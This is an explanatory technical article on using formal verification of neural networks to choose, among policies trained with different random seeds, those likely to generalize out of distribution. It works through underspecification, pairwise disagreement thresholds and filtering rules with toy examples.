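# Using formal verification to choose which of several trained policies will generalize

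## Why equally good policies fail differently, and what a verifier can prove

Formal verification of a neural network means using a program to prove that a statement about the network's outputs holds for every input in a given range. Researchers have mostly applied it to one trained network at a time, for instance to show that no small change to an image alters its classification. In *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning*, Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2023) instead use it to choose, from several networks trained for the same job, the ones likely to keep working in conditions that training did not cover.

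Most of the networks in this work are policies, which are trained networks that map what an agent observes to the action it takes. For example, a policy might map the position of a cart and the tilt of a pole standing on it to a push on the cart. Engineers usually train policies with reinforcement learning, in which the agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward $r_t$, after every step. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the expected total $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t]$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The initial weights and the order of the training examples are random. A single number, the random seed, determines both, so changing only the seed produces a somewhat different network.

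Amir and colleagues trained 16 policies on Cartpole, a standard task that involves keeping a pole upright on a moving cart, and varied only the random seed. During training, the cart started near the centre of a short platform with edges at −2.4 and 2.4, and all 16 policies earned high rewards. The researchers then tested every policy on 20,000 new instances with a much longer, shifted platform. Five still earned high rewards, while the other eleven scored from low to mediocre. Inputs like those in training, such as positions on the short platform, are called in-distribution, and inputs from conditions that training did not cover are called out-of-distribution, or OOD.

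The researchers could run the second test because they had built the second platform. Someone who must choose one policy to deploy often has candidates that look alike on every available test, and has neither labelled data from the new conditions nor a simulator of them. With either the data or a simulator, they could simply test all sixteen policies and keep the best.

### Why validation scores cannot separate the candidates

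Engineers validate a network on held-out data, meaning examples that they set aside before training but drew from the same source. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many different networks with about the same held-out score. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the distribution that supplies the training data and $\ell$ the loss, a measure of error on one example. Validation estimates the risk of a network $f$,

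$$R_{\mathcal{D}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big].$$

Many networks have a risk on $\mathcal{D}$ close to the lowest attainable, and are equally good there by definition. Training returns one of them, and the random seed helps determine which. Their risks on some other distribution $\mathcal{D}'$ can differ widely.

An epidemic model shows the mechanism with only two parameters instead of millions. In the standard model, the number of infected people $I$ changes at the rate $\beta (I/N) S - I/D$, where $N$ is the population, $S$ the number still susceptible, $\beta$ the transmission rate and $D$ the average duration of an infection. Early on, almost everyone is susceptible, so $S \approx N$ and the rate is roughly $(\beta - 1/D)\,I$. Early case counts therefore determine only the difference $\beta - 1/D$. The pairs $\beta = 0.5$, $D = 5$ and $\beta = 0.4$, $D =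 10$ both give a difference of 0.3 and fit the early data equally well, but the first predicts that about 23% of the population will be infected at the peak and the second about 40%. D'Amour and colleagues show two such fits whose predicted peaks differ by orders of magnitude.

They found the same thing in large networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of photographs, changing only the seed. On ordinary held-out photographs the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, mean accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on clean photographs barely predicted its accuracy on corrupted ones. The spread was much smaller under some other shifts, at 0.3 points for changes in brightness and 0.2 for ObjectNet,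 a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings. But even on ObjectNet, copies with nearly equal accuracy made errors on different images. Two copies gave different answers on 51% of ObjectNet images on average, compared with 25% of ordinary photographs of the same classes.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a more familiar failure, in which the training data favour a shortcut. For example, skin-cancer classifiers have relied on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious lesions. Any network that fits such data as well as possible will use the marks, whatever its seed, so choosing among seeds doesn't help because there is no good candidate. Choosing can help only when training produces both good and bad candidates.

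In an early example from language models, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) describes 100 runs that further trained the same pre-trained copy of BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top. On held-out examples, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average. Accuracy varied far more on some kinds of sentence pairs built to defeat shallow word matching. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. On pairs of this kind, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19%, where guessing would give 50%. On another kind, with a prepositional phrase in the first sentence, it ranged from 4% to 76%. On misleading passive sentences, no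 run got more than 4% right.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up which found that the runs that had learned syntax and the runs that matched words lie in separate basins of the loss, which are low-error regions of the space of possible weights.

The small differences that remain in validation scores are also little help in choosing between policies. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes training BERT-Base 1,000 times to recognise paraphrases. The top 15% of seeds on the validation set did only 0.09% better than average on the test set, which came from the same source. Validation and test scores were more closely related for BERT-Large.

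### How much the seed matters in recent systems

The effect persists in newer models. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted a speech recogniser built on a two-billion-parameter language model to 460 hours of recorded English, using six seeds. Every run started from identical weights, so the seed affected only the order of the data and which units were randomly switched off during training. Word error rates differed between the best and worst seeds by 0.04 points on held-out recordings from the same corpus, but by 8.57 points on a different corpus, Common Voice. The seed with the lowest error rate on the original corpus, which validation would have selected, had the highest on Common Voice. With a model four times the size and three seeds, the gaps were 0.06 points on the original corpus and 2.66 on Common Voice. Training on a more varied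 960 hours of data reduced the seed's effect on differences in error rate between groups of speakers, but did not remove it.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) examines what networks learn in a simpler setting, using 270 small language-model-style networks trained to classify strings of parentheses. Two rules fit the training data perfectly: check that there are as many opening as closing symbols, or check that they nest properly. All 270 networks reached at least 99% in-distribution accuracy. On strings such as "))((", where the rules conflict, some networks counted, others leaned towards nesting, and a few used only the first symbol. Network depth and regularization, a training penalty on large weights, most influenced which rule a network learned. But with those settings fixed, changing only the starting weights or only the order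 of the data often moved out-of-distribution accuracy by ten points or more, and in the most extreme case by over ninety.

There is less quantitative evidence for policies. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) note in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* that runs with similar rewards can behave differently, and so differ in robustness and in how they fail. They change the training so that runs produce similar behavior. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), some seeds produced policies that turned a peg by dropping it above the hole and catching it again, which worked in simulation but tended to fail on the real robot. The team therefore trained several policies and chose among them with a noise test instead of a verifier. They added random noise to the policies' actions in simulation and kept the policy that succeeded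 most often. They report that this measure correlated well with real-world performance.

Other measurements found little variation, so not every pool of candidates has a wide spread. *MLToolBench* (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter agent with three reinforcement-learning seeds from the same starting point, and success rates had a standard deviation of 1.0 point both in-distribution and OOD. *PolyPythias* (2025) covers fifty language models pre-trained from different seeds. Accuracy on standard benchmarks was mostly consistent within each model size, except for two outliers, both of which had sudden jumps in training loss. Neither result rules out differences on individual inputs, because models with the same average success rate can fail on different inputs.

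### A verification query, worked by hand

A verifier takes a trained network $N$, a condition $P$ on its inputs and a condition $Q$ on its outputs, and searches for an input $x$ such that $P(x)$ and $Q(N(x))$ both hold. If it finds one, it returns SAT (satisfiable) along with that input. UNSAT means that no such input exists. Engineers usually write $Q$ to describe behaviour they do not want, so UNSAT means the network never behaves that way on inputs that satisfy $P$.

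Take a toy policy with one input, the cart's position $x$, and one output, a force $y$ that pushes right when positive. It has three hidden neurons, all rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive value unchanged and turn a negative one into zero:

$$h_1=\max(0,x),\qquad h_2=\max(0,-x),\qquad h_3=\max(0,x-2),$$
$$y=-h_1+h_2+3h_3.$$

Suppose training covered positions from −2 to 2. In that range $h_3$ is always zero and $y=-x$, so the policy pushes the cart back towards the centre. Deleting $h_3$ would not change the output anywhere in the range, so the networks with and without it would get the same score on any validation data drawn from that range.

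We now require the policy to push left whenever the cart is between 1 and 5. The condition on inputs is $1\le x\le 5$, and the unwanted output is $y\ge 0$. Since $x$ is positive, $h_1=x$ and $h_2=0$, so only $h_3$ needs two cases. If $x\le 2$, then $h_3=0$ and $y=-x$, which is at most −1, so there is no violation. If $x\ge 2$, then $h_3=x-2$ and $y=-x+3(x-2)=2x-6$, which reaches zero at $x=3$ and grows from there. The verifier returns SAT and might give the counterexample $x=4$, where $y=2$ and the policy drives the cart further away. If we narrow the range to $1\le x\le 2.5$, the second case gives at most $2(2.5)-6=-1$, so the verifier returns UNSAT. This result covers infinitely many positions, including those between 2 and 2.5 that training never reached.

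Real verifiers apply the same logic to many more neurons. Each ReLU is either on or off, and once all their states are fixed, the network is linear and the verification problem is easy to solve. But $n$ ReLUs allow up to $2^n$ combinations, so the computation needed for exact verification increases quickly as networks grow.

A verifier is sound if, whenever it returns UNSAT, no such input exists. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns SAT or UNSAT instead of "unknown". Many fast methods are sound but incomplete because they compute bounds on the outputs that are valid but too wide. On the range from 1 to 2.5, $h_1$ is at least 1 and $h_3$ is at most 0.5, so a method that bounds each neuron separately concludes that $y$ is at most $-1+3(0.5)=0.5$. The true maximum is −1, but the method cannot rule out $y\ge 0$ because it combines the smallest $h_1$ with the largest $h_3$,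 which never occur at the same position. Splitting the range at 2 lowers the upper bound to −1 on the left part and −0.5 on the right, which proves that $y<0$. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) classes the verifiers Marabou and NeuralSAT as sound and complete, and nnenum and PyRAT as sound only. The widely used α,β-CROWN is complete only if it continues such splitting exhaustively or passes the remaining cases to an exact solver.

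These guarantees assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, cite a benchmark aimed at rounding errors on which 3% of verifiers' verdicts were wrong. Each verification query also checks only one decision. Marzari and colleagues point out that a policy can pass at every step and still end in an unsafe state as small errors build up. Verifying whole trajectories requires a model of the environment and far more computation.

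Le and Cao's own experiment shows that a verifier can sharply distinguish networks that validation cannot. They trained ten classifiers of handwritten digits that differed only in seed. The networks' accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 points. For each network, they then used α,β-CROWN to try to prove, for 100 images, that changing each pixel by at most 0.007 would not alter the answer. It succeeded on 54.3% of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points across networks. The verifier had five minutes per image, so a missing proof does not necessarily mean that a harmful change exists. Le and Cao warn against simply choosing the network with the most proofs. On the digits, networks that did well on one half of the images also did well on the other half, but on photographs of the surface of Mars the correlation fell as low as 0.31, so a lead on a few sample images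 may be luck. Selecting a network for new conditions therefore calls for queries over the whole input domain $\Psi$, which is the full range of inputs over which one compares the candidates, usually given as a lower and an upper bound for each input.

We still have to choose which property to verify, and there are two options. One is to compare the candidates with each other and keep those whose outputs stay close everywhere in $\Psi$. This needs no description of correct behaviour, but it relies on the hypothesis that correct policies resemble each other while failing ones fail differently. *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (Amir, Maayan and colleagues, 2024) names this hypothesis after *Anna Karenina*. The other option is to write down a requirement, such as never driving forward when an obstacle is straight ahead, and keep the candidates for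 which the verifier finds no violation. This needs no hypothesis about how networks fail, but someone has to know in advance what the policy must not do.

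## Preparing the candidates, the input range and the measure of difference

To choose policies by comparing them, an engineer must first decide which networks to compare, over which inputs, and how to measure the difference between the networks. The verifier does not check these choices, so the usefulness of a proof that two policies stay close depends on the input range and the measure of difference.

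### Training and filtering the pool

Amir and colleagues built all their candidate pools, including the one for Cartpole, by changing only the random seed. The networks are small. The Cartpole policies have two hidden layers, with 32 and 16 ReLUs, and so do the policies for Aurora, a controller that decides how fast a computer sends data packets into a network. For Mountain Car, a task in which a car must climb out of a valley to reach a flag, the layers have 64 and 16. In the fourth benchmark, which involves no control, the networks receive ten numbers and learn to output the sum of the first two. They have three hidden layers of ten ReLUs each.

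The researchers then discarded networks that did poorly in-distribution. On Mountain Car, for example, a policy had to earn an average reward above 90 over 10,000 episodes in the training conditions. Without this filter, a network that had trained badly would look like one that generalizes badly. It would probably also disagree with all the others, and removing it would make the selection method look better than it is.

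The filter sets a minimum score and doesn't rank the policies that pass. Among the 16 Aurora policies, for instance, policy 4 earned less reward than policies 2 and 5 in-distribution but more than both OOD.

A much stricter filter would not separate the candidates either. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, trained 100 policies to drive a simulated taxi by imitating the same optimal driver, changing only the seed. They compared the policies with a model checker, a program that works out every state a system can reach and how likely it is to get there. When the task was to complete five jobs, 82 of the policies always finished and took the same action in every state they could reach, so no test on that task could have told them apart. The researchers then gave five of these 82 policies seven jobs to complete. One still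 always finished, one finished with probability 0.94, one finished with probability 0.18, and the other two never finished.

How many networks to train depends on how often training succeeds. Amir and colleagues trained 16 Cartpole policies, all of which passed the filter, but for Aurora they trained more than 100 and took 16 that had passed. They give no particular reason for the number 16, but a very small pool is risky because the method looks for policies that agree with each other, so it needs at least two good ones. Suppose that 5 in 16 seeds give a good policy, as in the Cartpole experiment, and that seeds are independent. A pool of five then has about a 50% chance of containing fewer than two good policies, while a pool of 16 has about a 2% chance. Larger pools require more comparisons, since $k$ candidates form $k(k-1)/2$ pairs, which is 120 pairs for 16 candidates and 4,950 for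 100.

For the arithmetic benchmark, the researchers trained 50 networks, all of which did well in-distribution, and tested them on 100,000 OOD inputs. They kept only the five best and the five worst as candidates. This pool is easier to sort because it has no middling networks, and someone choosing a network for unknown conditions could not build it. The benchmark can show that disagreement separates very good networks from very bad ones, but it provides little evidence about a typical set of seeds.

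Besides the seed, an engineer could vary the networks' depth, training settings or data, because the definitions Amir and colleagues use require only that two networks accept the same inputs and produce the same kind of output. Repeated training alone can produce different strategies. In *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021) trained several Aurora policies to similar rewards and used a verifier to find where each one failed to slow down on a congested link. Some failed only when the worst recent reading of packet loss was at least twice the best one. For others, the failures depended on how high the readings were, not on their ratio.

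Still, a flaw that comes from the architecture or the training settings may appear under every seed. In the parentheses experiment of Li and colleagues, network depth and regularization influenced the learned rule the most, so there is reason to vary them too. But varying the training can also produce harmless differences in output. A policy trained with a penalty on large forces may push more gently than one trained without it, and a distance function would count the gap against both.

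### Setting the input bounds

Bounding each input separately makes the input domain $\Psi$ a box. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025) distinguishes small boxes around individual data points from a single box covering a whole region of inputs. Small boxes suit the usual robustness checks, but they must be built around data points, and here the engineer has none from the new conditions. Amir and colleagues therefore used one large box per benchmark, or two for Cartpole.

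| Benchmark | Input | Range in the queries |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | cart position | −10 to −2.4, or 2.4 to 10 |
| | cart velocity | −2.18 to 2.66 |
| | pole angle | −0.23 to 0.23 |
| | pole's angular velocity | −1.3 to 1.22 |
| Mountain Car | car position | −2.4 to 0.9 |
| | car velocity | −0.4 to 0.134 |
| Aurora, for each of the last 10 time steps | latency gradient | −0.007 to 0.007 |
| | latency ratio | 1 to 1.04 |
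| | sending ratio | 0.7 to 8 |
| Arithmetic | each of the 10 numbers | −1,000 to 1,000 |

The Cartpole boxes exclude the training platform, so the researchers compared the policies only at positions absent from training. They ran the comparison on both sides of the platform and kept the larger disagreement. The arithmetic box includes the training range of −10 to 10, but that range fills only $10^{-20}$ of the box's volume.

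Some bounds follow directly from the scenario. In Mountain Car, the episode ends when the car reaches the new flag at 0.9, so positions further right do not matter. Setting Aurora's bounds takes more expertise. Its latency gradient measures how fast packet delays are rising, its latency ratio compares the current delay with the shortest seen so far, and its sending ratio divides packets sent by packets acknowledged. Amir and colleagues wanted to represent a link that can store very few packets and a sender that starts at up to eight times the link's capacity. Such a link drops surplus packets instead of queuing them, so delays hardly change, the latency gradient stays near 0 and the latency ratio stays near 1. At the highest sending rate, about one packet in eight gets through, so the sending ratio is about 8.

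Once the engineer has chosen the bounds, they are easy to write down. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes VNN-LIB, a standard file format for verification problems in which the engineer can state a bound for every input and output. Choosing the input bounds is harder when another network produces the inputs, because their range then has no obvious meaning. Amir and colleagues list this difficulty as a limitation of their method.

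### What a box gets wrong

A box allows every combination of values within its bounds, even those that never occur. In the Aurora box, for example, the latency gradient can be 0.007 at all ten time steps while the latency ratio stays at exactly 1. Delays would then rise in every interval without ever exceeding their minimum, which is hard to imagine on a real link. The later box may also allow unrealistic sending ratios, since its lower bound is 0.7 and Amir, Schapira and Katz state that the ratio is never below 1. But the later paper counts packets per interval, and under that definition the ratio can fall below 1 if acknowledgements for earlier packets arrive while the sender transmits little.

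Language is an extreme example. Networks that process text turn each sentence into a list of numbers, and *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* notes that a small region around one sentence may contain no other valid sentence.

Impossible inputs affect the comparison in one direction only. Let $R$ be the set of inputs that can really occur, and suppose that $\Psi$ contains all of them. For any distance function $d$,

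$$\max_{x\in R} d(N_1(x),N_2(x))\;\le\;\max_{x\in \Psi} d(N_1(x),N_2(x)).$$

If two policies stay close over the whole box, they also stay close on every real input. But a large difference over the box may come from an input outside $R$, so the method can remove a good policy for behaviour that would never occur in an episode. Amir, Schapira and Katz had the same problem when they checked single policies over several steps from arbitrary starting states. They could trust a proof that no violation existed, but a violation they found might have begun in a state the system would never enter. They ruled out some false alarms by adding the constraint that two consecutive Aurora inputs, which each contain a history of ten time steps, must agree on the nine they share. An engineer could add similar constraints when comparing two policies, for instance by linking the latency gradient to the latency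 ratio.

A more thorough remedy is to compute which states the policy can reach. *VESPA* (2026) describes a method that divides a set of initial states into boxes or similar shapes and passes each one through the policy and the environment, step by step. The computed region may be larger than the true one, and Marzari and colleagues warn that such estimates can become too coarse to decide anything. The method also needs a model of the environment, which has to describe the new conditions. On the five-job taxi task, for example, a comparison restricted to reachable states would have found no difference among the 82 policies. Reachable states also depend on the policy. A policy that lets the pole fall visits states that a better one never reaches, so a fair comparison has to cover the states that either policy can reach.

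The box can also be too narrow. Agreement over $\Psi$ holds for every probability distribution over $\Psi$, including ones nobody thought to test, but it does not extend beyond the bounds. Amir and colleagues kept the training bounds for the Cartpole velocities, although a cart has more room to gather speed on a platform 7.6 units long than on one of 4.8. In Mountain Car, the environment allows speeds of up to 0.4 in either direction, but the box includes rightward speeds only up to 0.134. The Aurora test settings allow latency gradients of up to 0.01, but the queries include only those up to 0.007. A policy that fails only in these gaps would still score well. Widening the box would close the gaps but also admit more impossible inputs.

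Amir and colleagues say they set some of the bounds to match the OOD scenario and took others from simulations of the trained policies. They do not say which are which, though uneven figures such as −2.18 and 2.66 look like simulation results. Only simulations run in the new conditions would reveal anything about those conditions, and the method is needed because no simulator of them is available. Bounds reveal much less than rewards would, since knowing how fast the cars travel does not tell anyone which policy reaches the flag. But someone without a simulator would have to guess the bounds, and the experiments do not show how well the selection works when the guesses are poor.

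### Choosing a distance function

For Aurora and the arithmetic networks, Amir and colleagues measured the difference between two networks on an input $x$ as $|N_1(x)-N_2(x)|$. This suits networks with a single output whose size matters. The verifier then searches the box for the largest such difference, which is the pairwise disagreement threshold (PDT).

Different outputs can produce the same behaviour. The Mountain Car environment treats any force above 2 as 2 and any force below −2 as −2, so outputs of 3 and 30 move the car in the same way. The absolute difference between them is still 27 unless the comparison applies the same limits.

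For Cartpole and Mountain Car, the researchers used a conditional measure that they call c-distance. It considers only those inputs on which both outputs satisfy a condition $c$:

$$\text{c-distance}(N_1,N_2)=\max_{\substack{x\in\Psi\\ N_1(x),\,N_2(x)\text{ satisfy }c}}|N_1(x)-N_2(x)|.$$

They computed it once with both outputs constrained to be at least zero and once with both constrained to be at most zero, and took the smaller result. They did this because good and bad policies may differ in the sign of an action and not just in its size. When the cart is at the edge of the platform, the direction of a push determines whether the episode ends, and its strength matters less.

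The formula does not fit this reason well, as two invented policies show. Suppose the cart's position $x$ runs from −10 to 10 and a reliable policy pushes it back towards the centre with force $N(x)=-x$. Policy A pushes in the same direction twice as hard, so $A(x)=-2x$. Policy B matches the reliable policy only up to position 8, and its force is $B(x)=-x+6\max(0,x-8)$. Beyond $x=9.6$ this force is positive, so it pushes the cart off the right-hand edge.

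| Distance from the reliable policy | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Largest absolute difference | 10 | 12 |
| c-distance, both outputs at least 0 | 10 | 0 |
| c-distance, both outputs at most 0 | 10 | 9.6 |
| Smaller of the two c-distances | 10 | 0 |

The absolute difference makes B the outlier, but the conditional measure makes A the outlier and rates B as identical to the reliable policy. This happens because the conditional measure excludes every input on which the two policies push in opposite directions, then takes the smaller value, which comes from the left half of the platform, where B behaves perfectly. A policy that always pushes left would also score well on this measure, because no input would satisfy the first condition, so the verifier would find no difference there and the smaller value would be zero.

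The c-distance does have a possible advantage, which may help explain why Amir and colleagues could use it successfully. Two good Cartpole policies might both push with force 5 in one direction or the other, depending on which way the pole leans, but switch direction at slightly different angles. Between those two angles the pole is almost upright and either push is harmless, yet the absolute difference there is 10, the largest possible. The c-distance skips these inputs and gives zero.

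If the sign of the output is what matters, an engineer can use the verifier to search for an input on which one policy's output is at least $\delta$ and the other's is at most $-\delta$. The distance is then the largest $\delta$ for which such an input exists. Policy B is at distance 2 from the reliable policy, since at $x=10$ their outputs are 2 and −10. Policy A never pushes in the opposite direction to the reliable policy, so its distance is 0. The two policies that switch at different angles would still be far apart by this measure unless the input domain excluded nearly upright poles.

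Policies that choose from a list of actions, such as left, right or stop, need another kind of measure. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) covers two common ones. Under ε-equivalence, corresponding outputs of the two networks differ by at most ε, which amounts to limiting the PDT. Top-1 equivalence, which *CEG4N* (2022) also uses, requires both networks to give their highest score to the same option on every input. This matches how the policies choose actions, but it treats a near-tie as a full disagreement and gives only a yes or a no, which is not enough to rank candidates. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) proposes a confidence-based version that requires the same choice only where a network's confidence is high enough. The lowest confidence level at which two policies always agree could then serve as a distance between them.

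## Measuring worst-case disagreement and removing the outliers

Given a pool of candidate policies, an input domain $\Psi$ and a distance function, an engineer can measure how much the policies' outputs differ. These distances don't measure performance directly, but the *Anna Karenina* hypothesis links the two. Amir and colleagues write that "successful decision rules are all alike", while every unsuccessful one fails in its own way. If this holds, policies whose outputs stay close on every input in $\Psi$ probably perform well throughout $\Psi$.

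### What the hypothesis assumes

When a task has one correct output for each input, good networks must be alike. Let $f^*(x)$ be the correct output and suppose that $N_1$ and $N_2$ both stay within $e$ of it. Then

$$|N_1(x)-N_2(x)|\le |N_1(x)-f^*(x)|+|f^*(x)-N_2(x)|\le 2e.$$

In the arithmetic benchmark, for example, two networks that never miss the true sum by more than 5 can never differ by more than 10. But two networks can also stay close to each other while both are far from $f^*$, so the claim that failing networks differ from each other is an empirical assumption. It is reasonable when failures come from randomness in training, since networks trained with different seeds behave differently outside the training range.

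The method assumes that good policies act alike, which may not be true in control tasks. If most driving policies in a pool pass an obstacle on the left and a few pass it on the right, those few will look like outliers even though all the policies avoid the obstacle. Amir and colleagues list as a limitation that their method assumes a single solution and cannot select policies that generalize by different strategies.

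### The largest distance between two policies

The pairwise disagreement threshold (PDT) of two networks is the smallest number that bounds their distance on every input in the domain:

$$\mathrm{PDT}_{d,\Psi}(N_1,N_2)=\min\{\alpha\ge 0 \;:\; d(N_1(x),N_2(x))\le \alpha \text{ for all } x\in\Psi\}.$$

The PDT equals the largest distance anywhere in $\Psi$, so a single input can determine it. Two policies that match almost everywhere have a large PDT if they differ widely in one small region of the domain. That region would barely affect an average over random inputs, but a deployed policy might spend most of its time there.

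Most verifiers accept one network at a time, so Amir and colleagues join the two candidates into one. The joined network feeds the same inputs into the first hidden layer of both candidates, which guarantees that the verifier compares them on the same input. The two halves have no connections between them, and the final layer contains the outputs of both. The verifier then checks whether any input $x$ in $\Psi$ gives $d(N_1(x),N_2(x))\ge\alpha$ for some chosen number $\alpha$. For the absolute difference, this means that either $N_1(x)-N_2(x)\ge\alpha$ or $N_2(x)-N_1(x)\ge\alpha$. The drawback is that the joined network is larger. For example, two Cartpole policies with 48 ReLUs each become a network with 96.

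Each query tests only one value of $\alpha$, so Amir and colleagues find the PDT by binary search. The engineer supplies an upper limit $M$ on the distance, and the search starts with the interval from 0 to $M$. At each step the verifier checks the midpoint $\alpha$. If it returns SAT, the networks differ by at least $\alpha$ on some input, so $\alpha$ becomes the lower end of the interval. If it returns UNSAT, they never differ that much, so $\alpha$ becomes the upper end.

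Take two small networks with one input and one output:

$$N_1(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x),\qquad N_2(x)=N_1(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2).$$

$N_1$ returns $x$. On a training range from −1 to 1, the extra term in $N_2$ is zero, so the networks are identical and no validation data from that range can distinguish them. Let $\Psi$ run from −10 to 10, with $M=16$ and a precision of 1. The distance between the networks is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2)$, which reaches $\alpha$ only when $x\ge\alpha+2$.

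| Query | $\alpha$ | Inputs that would satisfy it | Answer | Interval afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | $x\ge 10$ | SAT, at $x=10$ | 8 to 16 |
| 2 | 12 | $x\ge 14$ | UNSAT | 8 to 12 |
| 3 | 10 | $x\ge 12$ | UNSAT | 8 to 10 |
| 4 | 9 | $x\ge 11$ | UNSAT | 8 to 9 |

Four queries place the PDT between 8 and 9, and its exact value is 8. In general, the search takes $\log_2(M/\varepsilon)$ queries, rounded up, where $\varepsilon$ is the precision. The published pseudocode repeats until the two ends of the interval meet. With exact arithmetic, that would never happen here, because the upper end would keep approaching 8 without reaching it. Amir and colleagues stopped at a precision of 0.5 for Mountain Car, 1 for Cartpole and Aurora, and 20 for the arithmetic networks.

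The engineer sets the limit $M$ from knowledge of the task, and a value that is too low distorts the result without warning. With $M=4$, the search above would check 2 and 3, get SAT both times and stop between 3 and 4, although the true distance between the networks is 8. Every pair whose true distance exceeds $M$ would get about the same score. One extra query at $\alpha=M$ can detect this problem, since it should return UNSAT if $M$ is high enough.

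Each SAT answer also includes an input that the engineer can use to narrow the search. If the search checks $\alpha=4$ and the verifier returns $x=9$, where the networks differ by 7, the lower end can move to 7 instead of 4. The engineer can also confirm the SAT answer by running both networks on that input, whereas an UNSAT answer has no such simple check.

UNSAT at $\alpha=9$ shows only that two networks never differ by 9 or more, whereas a proof about a written requirement would show that a network meets it. The four queries don't show which network, if either, has the right output at $x=10$. Two identical copies of a policy that always drives off the platform have a PDT of zero. The verifier proves agreement, and only the hypothesis connects agreement with good performance. Amir and colleagues therefore state that their method cannot guarantee that the selected policies are correct or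 will generalize.

### Scoring the candidates and filtering the pool

A PDT describes a pair of candidates, but the engineer has to keep or remove candidates one by one. The disagreement score (DS) of a candidate is its average PDT with all the others in the pool. For a pool $\mathcal{N}$ of $k$ networks,

$$\mathrm{DS}_{\mathcal{N},d,\Psi}(N_i)=\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathrm{PDT}_{d,\Psi}(N_i,N_j).$$

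The selection procedure first computes the PDT of every pair and stores the results in a table. It then repeats three steps:

1. Compute the DS of each remaining candidate, counting only its distances to other remaining candidates.
2. Stop if the scores are nearly identical.
3. Otherwise, remove the candidates with the highest scores.

The procedure also stops after a number of rounds that the engineer sets in advance. All the verification happens before the first round, so the engineer can try several removal rules on the same table with almost no extra computation. Recomputing the scores matters because an extreme outlier raises every other policy's average, and removing it can make smaller differences among the rest easier to see.

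Amir and colleagues tried three removal rules:

- PERCENTILE removes a fixed share of the candidates with the highest scores, which they set at 25%.
- MAX sorts the scores, finds the largest gap between neighbouring scores and removes every candidate above that gap.
- COMBINED works out what PERCENTILE and MAX would each remove in the current round, and applies whichever removes more.

Consider a pool of six. Candidates A, B, C and D have a PDT of 1 with each other. E and F have a PDT of 8 with each of those four and of 10 with each other. The scores are

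$$\mathrm{DS}(A)=\frac{3\cdot 1+2\cdot 8}{5}=3.8,\qquad \mathrm{DS}(E)=\frac{4\cdot 8+10}{5}=8.4,$$

with B, C and D scoring the same as A, and F the same as E. Under MAX, the largest gap lies between 3.8 and 8.4, so E and F both go in the first round. The four that remain all score 1, and the procedure stops. Under PERCENTILE, a quarter of six is 1.5, which we can round down to one. E and F are tied, so suppose that E goes. F now scores 8 and the others score 2.75, so F goes in the next round. COMBINED follows MAX here because MAX removes two candidates at once.

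Each rule needs the stopping test. PERCENTILE removes a quarter of the pool however small the differences are, and MAX can find a largest gap unless all the scores are equal. The engineer has to define "nearly identical", because the pseudocode doesn't. In some runs, Amir and colleagues also stopped once no disagreement score exceeded 2, which limits the size of the scores rather than how much they vary. Such a limit has to be set relative to the task's outputs, since a difference of 2 would be tiny for the arithmetic networks.

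Rounding may also have affected how many candidates survived. If PERCENTILE rounds down, a pool of 16 shrinks to 12, 9, 7, 6, 5, 4 and then 3, where it stays because a quarter of three rounds down to zero. That takes seven iterations, and Amir and colleagues report that their Cartpole run also converged on three policies after seven. Under this reading, the rule would have left three policies however much they disagreed, so an engineer should check the PDTs among the survivors before concluding that they agree. When only two candidates remain, the method cannot choose between them because both have the same DS, which depends only on the distance between them.

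The score also shows where the hypothesis does its work. Suppose that $g$ good candidates behave identically, while $b$ failing candidates are each at distance $c$ from the good ones and at distance $h$ from each other. The good candidates have the lower score when

$$bc<gc+(b-1)h,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \frac{h}{c}>\frac{b-g}{b-1}.$$

On Cartpole, with five good policies and eleven that did worse, the right-hand side is 0.6. So the good policies can be in the minority and still score best, as long as the failing ones are more than 60% as far from each other as they are from the good ones. If the failing policies share one mistake, $h$ is small and the procedure removes the good policies first.

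### Choosing among the survivors

The procedure returns a set, but an engineer usually needs one policy. The final scores are little help in choosing one, because the procedure stops when they are nearly equal. If the remaining policies' PDTs are small, the choice matters less, since no input in $\Psi$ makes their outputs differ by more than the largest of those PDTs. Small differences can still add up over an episode, because each action affects what the policy observes next.

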